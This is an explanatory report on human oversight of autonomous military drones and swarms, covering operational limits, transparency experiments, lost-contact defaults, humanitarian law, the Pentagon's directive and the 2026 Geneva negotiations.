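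The Autonomous Warfare Command would also be one of several headquarters responsible for autonomous systems. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reported on a memo directing the Army to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, and *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would set up a component command. US Southern Command has launched its own autonomous warfare command to use such systems, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub Unified Command*. With so many headquarters involved, someone would need to settle a clash like the one between the two brigades, and it isn't yet clear who.

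The Pentagon is also developing software to translate a commander's intent for machines. In January the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The software is meant to turn intent expressed by voice, text or touch into actions by machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, one of the officials behind it, wanted people to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, and said the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". In the fuel example, that would include knowing that a weight of 0.4 sends the drones into town.

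Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Pentagon announced it had advanced the programme, which lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of vehicles. Results will follow when the challenge is complete. The Pentagon says the software will reduce operators' work and give commanders more options, but the announcement includes no figures for how many vehicles one person directed or how often the software misinterpreted an order. It is also unclear whether the commander would address the software directly or go through the operator, who might either catch a misunderstanding or introduce one.

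Donovan contrasted plain language with clicking through menus, and most commanders would surely prefer plain language. Menus are slow, but a commander who picks each setting from a list knows what it is. After a spoken order, the software picks the settings, and the commander has to find out what they are.

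## Which measures help people keep oversight?

A commander who can't check every setting the software picks can still limit the damage a bad setting could do. Boulanin and colleagues list the main limits as the type of target, the area, the duration and the weapon's effects. People set these before launch, so they still apply when the radio fails.

### Limits on area, time, targets and attacks

Limits on area and time reduce a weapon's chances of meeting something the commander didn't expect. Suppose a drone is searching farmland for rocket launchers, and its software would mistake certain lorries for launchers. The lorries turn up at random, on average once an hour in every 50 square kilometres. A drone that searches 25 square kilometres for four hours will meet two on average, and the chance that it meets at least one is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent. If the commander limits it to 5 square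 kilometres and one hour, the average falls to 0.1 and the chance to about 10 per cent.

The same limits make the drone much less likely to find a real launcher if nobody knows where one is. They reduce its chances far less if a scout saw a launcher in those 5 square kilometres ten minutes ago. Tight limits therefore shift searching from the weapon to the reconnaissance before the attack.

An area limit is also only as reliable as the map it uses. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports that the digital map at Fort Campbell left out the town's trees, so the operator had to draw no-go zones by hand to keep the robots away from them. A list of protected buildings may be incomplete too, for example if it includes a school but not a barn where families took shelter the night before.

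A narrow target profile stops the weapon from attacking things that only vaguely resemble a target, but it also makes it miss some real ones. Even with a narrow profile, the weapon would attack an abandoned army truck that villagers have loaded with their furniture, because the truck still matches the profile.

A cap on the number of attacks limits the harm when every drone in a group makes the same mistake. Since drones that lose contact can't count one another's attacks, designers can divide the allowance before take-off. If the commander permits two attacks by a group of twelve, two of the drones get permission for one attack each. If the enemy shoots down those two before they attack, the other ten can't use their permissions.

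Commanders can also try to control the surroundings, for example by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or putting up barriers on land. Armies have long used fences and warning signs to keep people out of minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures proved ineffective.

The evidence for limits comes mostly from their long use. By 2020, people were already setting strict limits on every existing autonomous weapon, according to Boulanin and colleagues. Armed forces can clearly work with limits, but nobody seems to have measured how many mistaken attacks the limits prevent.

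### Playbooks

Playbooks like Golden Horde's make a group easier to predict. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a similar library of tactics for one of the swarms at Fort Campbell. In "building surveillance", four drones inspect the sides of a building and a fifth inspects the roof. An operator who orders this knows roughly what the five drones will do without following any of them. Planners combined tactics from the library into a mission and could rehearse it beforehand with simulated vehicles.

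The playbook idea also inspired the rival swarm that Northrop Grumman brought to Fort Campbell, where one person controlled 174 robots. That is good evidence that playbooks make large groups manageable, at least for reconnaissance. The team took little part in the later phases of the mission because its ground robots couldn't steer precisely enough to enter buildings.

Tactics that work separately can interfere with one another. Brown and Adams explain that mission plans often started many building-surveillance tactics at once, from a small launch zone where satellite positioning could be off by five metres. Drones blocked each other's paths, and a blocked drone had to hover while it planned a new route, draining a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The team simulated this congestion before the exercise. Playbook tests therefore need to cover combinations of tactics, which brings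 back some of the complexity the playbook was supposed to remove.

### Training and authority

Training teaches operators what the system can and can't do. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that an interface gives people control only if they have learned to use it well, and that software that keeps learning in service requires new kinds of training. This is expensive, since operators may need retraining after every update. Training can also weaken oversight, as it did when Patriot crews learned to trust their software without question. A better course would include many bad recommendations for trainees to catch.

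Clear authority addresses the separate risk that several people may each assume somebody else will step in. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, recommends writing down who answers for what. In his example, the interface's engineers answer for showing uncertainty faithfully, the operator for monitoring and intervening, the commander for objectives and acceptable risk, and the organisation for training and procedures. Without such a list, he warns, blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest the machine. Researchers call that person the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb the impact of a crash.

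Overseers need more than formal responsibility. Longo cites research on what an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An operator who must ask permission to stop an attack lacks the power to change the outcome when time is short. Armed forces could let the operator stop an attack without permission but require the commander's agreement to resume it. The drawback is that a nervous operator would sometimes halt a good mission.

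### Do people decide better when the machine explains itself?

Once the mission is under way, the operator depends on the display. The best-known guide to what it should show is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels loosely follow Endsley's levels of situational awareness. For a drone that has noticed a vehicle by a barn, each level could mean the following.

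| Level | What the machine reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goals and intentions | "Going to inspect the vehicle by the barn" |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "Its shape resembles a launcher, and no other drone is closer" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | "Arriving in 40 seconds; may lose contact behind the ridge" |

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested whether the higher levels of transparency help. They asked 131 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. Software recommended one vehicle each time and was right three times in four. For half the missions, participants saw little more than how the software ranked these criteria. For the other half, they also saw how it had calculated each vehicle's score.

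Among participants who saw no confidence labels, the extra information raised acceptance of good advice from 85 to 91 per cent. Rejection of bad advice hardly changed (72 to 73 per cent). In 100 missions with 75 good recommendations and 25 bad ones, that means about 82 correct decisions with less information and 86 or 87 with more, but participants followed about seven of the 25 bad recommendations in either case. With more information, they also decided faster, reported slightly less workload and trusted the software more.

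The screen showed the information people needed to catch the software's errors. For example, if the software had overlooked a traffic jam, its symbol was missing from the detailed graph but still visible on the map. People may find a missing symbol hard to notice, or they may not have checked.

Showing how confident the software was didn't fix this. About half the participants also saw a label on each recommendation saying the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They rejected 74 per cent of the bad advice labelled somewhat confident, but only 64 per cent of the bad advice labelled highly confident. Relying more on highly confident advice was sensible, since it was right nine times in ten. But it means operators are most likely to accept an error made with high confidence, such as a bus identified as a troop carrier. Overall, the labels made no difference to accuracy.

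Letting people choose how much to see did not help either. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found that participants asked for the detailed display on only 41 per cent of missions. They asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. In the second of two experiments, almost a quarter of participants never asked for it. The paper also pooled six experiments and found the same pattern as in 2024. More transparency improved people's decisions by making them better at accepting good advice. It did not make them better at rejecting bad advice, and it made them more inclined to agree.

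If explanations make people agree too readily, the recommendation itself may be part of the problem. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students the same kind of task with and without recommendations. Without recommendations, participants were better at noticing when the system's information was wrong, but they chose more slowly and picked the worse vehicle more often. A display could perhaps show the evidence first and the recommendation a few seconds later, though a ship under missile attack doesn't have time for that delay.

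These experiments come from overlapping research teams and use much the same task, in which students choose between vehicles. Other results are more mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 experiments. In one, which involved several unmanned vehicles, transparency improved both the acceptance of good plans and the rejection of bad ones. Transparency raised workload in only two of the 17. Nine measured situational awareness, which improved in some but not in others. In one experiment, licensed nuclear operators detected fewer problems in the plant itself when extra displays showed them what its automation was doing. Similarly, an operator busy reading the explanation for a drone's plan could fail to notice a bus.

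Explanations therefore generally don't seem to add much work, but they don't generally seem to expose the machine's mistakes reliably either. They are still worth having, because they help people use good advice quickly. How designers present them also matters. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) compared four versions of an interface for supervising robots and found that one way of adding information produced no more trust than leaving it out. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain artificial intelligence add complexity and can even weaken human control.

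For groups, Longo recommends showing conflicting data and gaps in the software's information instead of merging everything into one score or colour. If two drones report conflicting data about a vehicle, the operator should see the conflict. The advice is reasonable, but Longo calls his recommendations working hypotheses, and the experiments above give some reason to doubt that every operator will use this information.

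### Alerts and requests for approval

An alert saves the operator from finding the problem unprompted. Software might flag a drone that leaves its area or two sensors that contradict each other. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite some earlier experiments in which graded alarms, with a middle setting such as "potentially too high", worked better than on-off alarms. Participants had another task to do at the same time, as most operators would.

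The main drawback of alerts is false alarms. If each of 100 drones raises one false alarm every two hours, the operator gets 50 an hour, nearly one a minute. Designers can raise the threshold for an alert, but then the software will miss more real problems. The software also can't alert the operator to kinds of problems it can't detect.

Requests for approval make a person look at the target before anything irreversible happens. Boulanin and colleagues describe four arrangements: a person chooses each target unaided, chooses from the software's list, approves a target the software has chosen, or can only veto it. They add that a weapon that supposedly needs approval is in effect autonomous if people only rubber-stamp the software's choice.

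Approval let commanders reject the white pickups in the Pentagon's trial, but it takes time and needs a working link. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, an operator could approve the teams the software formed and their tasks. At 20 seconds per decision, approving all 30 tasks would take 10 minutes, while approving each of the 450 subtasks would take two and a half hours. Approving whole tasks is practical for delivering blankets after a flood, but in an attack the subtasks may include the individual targets, which the operator most needs to see.

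An approval can also remain in force after the situation has changed, as with the tanks that scattered before the drones arrived. Designers can make approvals expire, for example after two minutes or if the target moves more than 100 metres.

### When contact is lost

Every platform needs instructions for what to do if it loses contact with its operators, and each option has a drawback. A drone that flies home leaves its area unwatched, so an enemy could drive drones away just by jamming them. A drone that circles and waits uses up its battery within range of enemy guns. One that destroys itself may injure people below, and one that continues its attack is beyond anyone's control.

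Several drones flying home at once can also get in each other's way. At Fort Campbell, drones returned automatically when their batteries ran low, and Brown and Adams list these returns among the causes of congestion over the launch zone. Jamming could send a whole group back in the same minute.

Designers also have to decide how long a signal must be missing before a drone treats contact as lost. At Fort Campbell, buildings and trees often blocked the signal, so a drone that went home at every interruption would have achieved very little. A drone that waits 60 seconds before it reacts will ignore most short gaps, but at 20 metres a second it flies 1.2 kilometres in that time.

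A drone can also have different defaults for different functions when it loses contact. After a minute without a signal, for example, it could lock its weapon but keep filming. Sometimes other drones can relay messages to it. In a trial of task-sharing software for Northrop Grumman's swarm, robots out of contact with the control station could still take on tasks through other robots. A relay like this could carry orders to stop or to attack.

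### Logs and reviews

Investigators can use logs to establish who was responsible for a mistaken attack and to prevent the next one, though this comes too late for the people already harmed. Data tapes from the *Vincennes* let investigators establish that the airliner had been climbing. In Libya, no public record showed whether a drone had chosen its own target.

Longo recommends recording both the outcome and the reasons available at the time. Reviewers could then tell whether an operator was overloaded, broke the rules, or reasonably disagreed with them. An overloaded operator may need a better display rather than punishment.

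Logging also has drawbacks. A one-way drone has to transmit its log before it strikes, and an enemy who captures a drone may be able to read its log. Operators who know that reviewers will examine every click may start acting to protect themselves. A review also achieves little if its findings don't reach the operators, as happened with Patriot's test results.

### Losing a third of the group

Longo applies two conditions for meaningful human control to teams of people and swarms. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons its users care about, including when either changes. "Tracing" requires at least one responsible person or institution to understand, or be able to understand, what the system can do and how it might cause harm. People must control the purpose, the boundaries and the morally important classifications, but they don't have to direct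 every drone. *GURU* (2026), which simulated teams of uncrewed aircraft in contested conditions, similarly aims to move people from piloting to setting intent and limits, handling exceptions and authorising action. Longo's report reviews earlier research and is mainly about disaster response, so his conditions are worth trying on a military case.

Suppose that at 14:00 twelve drones start watching 24 square kilometres of farmland for rocket launchers. All have cameras. Three also carry a small warhead, and each of these may attack once, with the operator's approval. The mission ends at 15:00. At 14:20 a jammer cuts off four drones in the east, one of them armed. Five minutes later, shelling drives 200 people out of a village and into the eastern fields, on foot and on tractors.

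A drone that has been out of contact for a minute locks its weapon, films for ten more minutes and then flies home.

| Measure | Eight drones in contact | Four drones out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Area limit | Little help, since the civilians are moving into the area | Little help, for the same reason |
| Target profile | Excludes people on foot, but a tractor towing long pipes might match | Same, with nobody to check |
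| One attack per armed drone | At most two attacks | At most one attack |
| End of mission at 15:00 | Ends the danger within 35 minutes | Same, if the drone's clock works |
| Display with times of last contact | Shows which views are current | Shows that the view of the east dates from 14:20 |
| Request for approval | Lets the operator reject a bad target | Can't reach the operator |
| Weapon lock after a minute's silence | Not triggered | Prevents any attack from 14:21 |
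| Log | Available during the mission | Available once the drones are home |

The weapon lock helps most in the east, where it takes effect four minutes before the first civilians arrive. If designers had instead allowed a jammed drone to attack without approval, only the target profile would have protected a farmer on a tractor.

At 14:30, one of the eight drones still in contact finds a launcher beside a barn at the edge of the silent zone, and an armed drone asks the operator for approval. The picture shows no people. A display showing only "67 per cent of drones operational" gives the operator no reason to hesitate. Shading the fields behind the barn and marking them "last seen 14:20" would give one, because a tractor travelling at 20 km/h can cover more than three kilometres in ten minutes.

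The commander may have heard about the shelling from another unit without knowing that the nearest drones have gone silent. Neither the commander nor the operator has all the information, so the operator should be able to suspend attacks near the barn and report the loss of contact at once. The silent drones start for home at 14:31, and their recordings could show the tractors by about 14:40, but the launcher may well have fired by then.

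### Do strict limits defeat the purpose?

Critics of strict limits worry that a launcher could escape because the operator waited. Armed forces want autonomous weapons because they can search wide areas, react quickly and keep working under jamming. A weapon that must stay in a small area, wait for permission and hold fire when jammed loses much of this advantage. An enemy who learns that the weapon locks when jammed could protect every launcher with a cheap jammer. Hepworth and colleagues raise a similar objection to constant supervision.

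Boulanin and colleagues reply that commanders need predictable weapons for their own purposes. Predictability lets them plan and protect their soldiers, and armed forces have historically used technology to gain more control over force. In the example, the time limit lets a commander send infantry into those fields at 15:05, because the commander knows that the drones will stop at 15:00. If the drones could keep hunting for eight hours, the infantry would have to wait until the evening or risk an attack by their own side.

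This reply works well for limits on area, time and targets, which commanders already use to keep friendly forces apart. It works less well for approvals and weapon locks, which can save civilians but also cause forces to miss real opportunities under jamming. Their value depends on the place. Boulanin and colleagues tested combinations of measures on fictional missions with a group of experts and concluded that no single combination would suit every mission. Letting weapons carry on without contact may suit a submarine hunt in deep water, but over farmland next to a village under fire, it would mean relying on the drones to tell a launcher from a tractor carrying pipes.

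## What do law and policy require?

Whether a commander may let drones keep operating without contact near a village is also a legal question. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to all weapons, but McFarland points out that none of its treaties mentions autonomous ones. Lawyers therefore have to infer the limits from general rules written with human soldiers in mind. The United States has added its own policy, and states have been discussing in Geneva since 2014 whether they need new rules.

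### Duties that depend on oversight

The main rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty from 1977. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only fighters and military objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. They must also take precautions, such as doing everything feasible to check what the target is. The United States, Israel and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol, but most states regard these core rules as customary law, which binds all states.

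An honest mistake doesn't automatically break the law. A pilot who bombs a school bus after careful checks indicated it was a troop carrier has made a terrible error but may have acted lawfully. Whether an attack was lawful therefore depends heavily on what people knew and what they could have found out.

Whether an attack is proportionate can also change during a mission. In the earlier example with the fuel depot and the bridge, a commander might lawfully accept some risk to people living near the bridge to cut off the enemy's fuel. Once the depot has burned down, striking the bridge carries the same risk but gains almost nothing, so it could be unlawful.

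Article 57 of the protocol requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. It doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent. Suppose a drone films a bus stopping beside its target, and the picture never reaches a person. One lawyer could argue that nothing had become apparent, since the duty falls on people and no person knew. Another could reply that the armed force had chosen a system that kept the picture from its own operator, and that the same article requires "constant care" to spare civilians.

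### How much intervention is enough?

McFarland reasons that because these duties fall on people, people must be able to intervene enough to meet whatever duties they have in an operation. He argues that humanitarian law doesn't explicitly demand any particular type or amount of intervention. An operator who must call off an attack on a bus, for example, needs some way to learn about the bus and stop the attack.

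McFarland separates hands-on control, such as aiming and pulling a trigger, from the wider ways armed forces control violence, such as weapon reviews, training and target vetting. Autonomy mainly takes over the hands-on part. With a manual weapon, the operator's duty is mostly to use it in a certain way. With an autonomous one, he thinks the duty becomes more like risk management, in which people watch for developments that make an unlawful attack unacceptably likely, and respond to them. On this view, a drone that searches an empty desert for five minutes would need little watching, and one that searches a town for eight hours would need a great deal.

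The word "unacceptably" is the weak point, because the law sets no numerical threshold. McFarland acknowledges that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, although armed forces often accept a lower one in practice. He adds that even if autonomy reduces people's ability to intervene, it may not make a forbidden outcome more likely.

Lawyers can also disagree about whether the law requires people to keep the ability to stop an attack, or only to use that ability if they have it. Artillery is lawful even though nobody can recall a shell, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while the Harpy NG can circle for nine hours. The most sensible reading is probably that a force may use a weapon it can't recall only for as long as its checks before launch remain a good guide to what the weapon will hit.

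### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever weapons they use, and may owe compensation. It is harder to hold an individual criminally responsible.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes that the commander knew about, or should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish. International judges have disagreed about what "should have known" means. In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required that the commander already had information pointing to the crimes. In 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court took a stricter view in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, writing that commanders have an active duty to find out about their subordinates' crimes. The court's appeals judges acquitted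 Bemba in 2018, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of commanding troops abroad from a distance.

That disagreement would matter a great deal with a distributed system. Suppose drone 4 films children entering a barn at 10:02 and reports this to drone 7, but the overloaded network drops the message. At 10:06 drone 9 hits the barn, and no person knew what drone 4 had filmed. On the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading, the commander would probably escape blame unless earlier reports had warned that the network dropped messages. On the stricter reading, a prosecutor could ask why the commander hadn't found out before launch that the network could drop messages.

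A commander may also know that mistakes will happen without knowing which attacks will go wrong. If a drone picks the wrong target once in every 50 attacks, a commander who orders 200 attacks should expect about four errors, and the chance of none is only about 2 per cent (0.98²⁰⁰). The commander can therefore be almost certain that some attack will hit the wrong target and still have no reason to cancel any particular one. Artillery officers face a similar problem, since some shells always go astray. The error rate is most useful before launch, when the commander must decide whether the weapon can lawfully be used in that place.

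Command responsibility is also hard to apply to these cases, because it concerns crimes by human subordinates. It applies normally if an operator deliberately sends drones against civilians. But if software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, there may be no crime by a subordinate, and a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to launch was criminal, which usually requires intent or knowledge. Hepworth and colleagues, who proposed "meaningful human command", may be right that there is no gap in responsibility in general, but a criminal court needs proof of what a particular person knew or intended.

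The opposite worry is that courts or armed forces will punish operators for events they could hardly have controlled. In a civilian example from 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Investigators faulted both the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and Uber's weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly to blame, but her job was the kind of monitoring that people do badly.

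An armed force that wants a culprit could easily treat a drone operator the same way. The Geneva draft of December 2025 would oblige states to ensure "individual accountability" for the use of autonomous weapons. That obligation could increase the pressure to blame whoever sat at the screen, unless people also get enough information and time. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, argued to delegates in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

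### The Pentagon's directive

In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires realistic testing, training and doctrine as well as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't cover mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

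Lawfare explains that the directive bans no weapons, though many people, including some inside the Pentagon, have believed that it bans some. It determines which weapons need an extra review by senior officials before the armed forces develop or field them. Weapons that are semi-autonomous in every mode are normally exempt, as are some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

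The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* criticises the directive for not defining an "appropriate" level of judgment. Officials can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need, and when the clinic wrote, the Pentagon appeared never to have used the review. The vagueness has some justification, since a missile defence crew and someone operating a drone over a town need different amounts of time and information. But it means that two officers could cite the same sentence and still disagree completely about a weapon.

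The 2023 version of the directive is probably still in force. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise it, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The aims were to remove needless obstacles to fielding systems quickly and to adapt AI from companies and open-source projects for the armed forces. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, and an order to revise a directive doesn't cancel it.

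Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgment. Patriot's history supports his concern about testing, though it also shows that test results have to reach the crews. The administration's argument also has some force, because developers can now retrain a drone's software within a day. If a review took many months, officials would be approving a version that troops had already stopped using.

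The revision also reopened an argument about definitions, which Just Security argued in July needed an update but not an overhaul. The phrase "specific target groups" is unclear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack such a group if an operator has selected it, and DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon counts "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous. The phrase could mean one particular column of tanks, which an operator would have to find first. But if it could also mean all the tanks in a valley, a swarm could search the valley, choose which tanks to attack and still count as semi-autonomous, which would normally exempt it from the senior review. The scattered tanks in the first section fall somewhere between these two readings.

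A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill elaborates on the phrase, for example by requiring that weapons allow human operators to supervise them. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the bill still didn't spell out what the judgment would look like. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the president could order the Pentagon to rewrite with a single memorandum.

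### What changed in the Geneva text

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked on the elements of a possible agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block any proposed wording.

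The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using these weapons if people can't anticipate and limit their effects as humanitarian law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it, including limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. The group adopted its final report in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called that version "significantly watered down" and named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. A week later, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result more favourably at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

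| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law that applies | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch; "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
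| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | No reference |
| Changes to the mission | Software must not make significant changes without human intervention | A paragraph on this remains, and Türkiye reads it as allowing autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or something similar | Not among the deletions that Human Rights Watch lists |

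Human Rights Watch also reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. Those words weren't in the December draft, so negotiators presumably added them in 2026 and then took them out.

The removal of design and development matters for groups of machines because engineers decide how a swarm reassigns tasks, what it reports and whether it can receive an abort command from a neighbouring drone before a commander receives it. A rule that covers only the swarm's use applies after those choices have been made. However, the chair pointed out that the report still includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

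Because of the "and/or" in the December draft, a drone that nobody can call off would satisfy that measure if it destroyed itself after an hour. Self-destruction limits how long the danger lasts, but it wouldn't protect a farmer who drives into view after 20 minutes.

Delegates argued at length about the new word order. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the final week, records their reasons. Israel thought people would be inclined to read "human judgment and control" as ongoing human control over the machine. It preferred "control and human judgment", because people can also exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Pakistan objected that if only the judgment is called human, somebody might conclude that a machine can control itself. Norway also disliked the change but would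 accept it if the rest of the text preserved the essence of human control.

Delegates also disagreed about the list of measures. A draft from that week had dropped the limit on the number of attacks, and Norway, Nigeria and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked to restore it. Norway called the limit a practical way to make people reauthorise a weapon periodically. The ICRC wanted all the measures to apply to every autonomous weapon, with details varying by case. Israel regarded the measures as examples of practical tools that states might use where appropriate.

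The ICRC also wanted to restrict targets to objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a barn becomes a military target only if soldiers use it, for example to store shells. If the soldiers move out overnight, the barn is civilian again and looks the same from the air. The ICRC's restriction would directly address the problem of old information, but it would also put many lawful targets off limits to autonomous weapons.

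### A weapon spread over several machines

Rules for autonomous weapons do little to govern distributed systems if the definition excludes them. An earlier Geneva draft described an autonomous weapon as "an integrated combination" of weapons and technology. Article 36 (2025) warned that this wording could imply that all functions must be in one physical unit, although in practice they may be more dispersed.

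Suppose one drone films a road, a computer in a truck picks out a target, and a second drone attacks it. On the narrow reading, none of the three would be an autonomous weapon, because the first drone and the computer are unarmed and the second drone doesn't select the target. Yet together they find and kill someone without a person choosing the target. An armed force could then avoid the rules by moving the software into another vehicle.

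The December draft instead refers to a "functionally integrated combination". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists "functionally" among the chair's additions. The new word largely addresses Article 36's warning, because the three machines clearly function together, but it doesn't establish where such a system ends. The draft calls for a legal review before deployment and another after any modification that significantly affects how the weapon selects targets. If a brigade connects a new camera drone to a network of 50 machines, somebody has to decide whether the brigade has created a new weapon, modified an existing one or only added a camera.

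The chair clarified two more points on 4 September, before the group adopted the report. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for. A drone with an autonomous mode is therefore covered even if its makers sell it mainly for supervised attacks. The chair also explained that in Geneva a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system chooses targets within it, the system still counts as autonomous, so a swarm hunting for any tanks in a valley would be covered. This explanation is clearer than the Pentagon's similar phrase, but it leaves some doubt about a formation that has scattered since the operator saw it.

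### Must control last throughout the attack?

The sharpest argument of the final week was about what people must be able to do after launch. Ireland proposed that they should "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgment throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict "the very notion of autonomy". Singapore also argued that such control would be impossible in practice, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

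Norway disagreed with that reading of the Irish proposal. In its view, whenever the law requires people to make a judgment, they must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point, but they don't need to control the weapon constantly. A judgment before activation may sometimes be enough, but the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

The ICRC similarly told delegates that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Israel objected to wording that might require a human determination for each use. It argued that humanitarian law doesn't require one, and that people can exercise judgment through measures they take beforehand.

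Singapore's example suits a ship under missile attack but not a drone that searches farmland for an hour. Norway's formula works fairly well for both. It would require little of a Phalanx crew during the few seconds of an engagement, but anyone who sent a weapon like the original Harpy into a place where circumstances were likely to change would have difficulty meeting it.

Pakistan identified a different risk in a draft sentence that allowed people to exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" that the attack will comply with the law. A commander could satisfy the sentence by making that determination in good faith before launch, even if no one could then restrain the weapon, for example because it was a drone with no receiver. Pakistan distinguished between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is the ability to act.

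### Binding rules or existing law?

These arguments about wording are part of a larger one about whether states should negotiate a treaty. The campaign group Article 36 helped to popularise the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many states and organisations now want a binding rule based on it. No humanitarian law treaty currently contains the phrase. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal published during November's conference, the ICRC warned states to act now to preserve such control. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommended that a treaty also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly.

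Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing rules are too general to guide soldiers and engineers. Austria told the preparatory meeting in September that states needed legal clarity and should avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Human Rights Watch cited concerns about ethics, security and accountability, as well as reports that armed forces were already using these weapons. It counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

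Russia told the same meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. It also argued that these weapons can reduce the harm from attacks. That is possible, for instance if a precise drone replaces an artillery barrage, but it depends on the drone recognising its targets. Russia gave the meeting no evidence about how well drones do this. The United States has preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Israel, like Russia, considers existing law sufficient.

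The September debate weakens the claim that existing law is enough. Norway and Israel both accept that humanitarian law applies, but they disagreed on whether it can require people to reassess an attack after launch. A drone designer who wanted to comply would get a different answer from each country. More precise rules, binding or not, would help.

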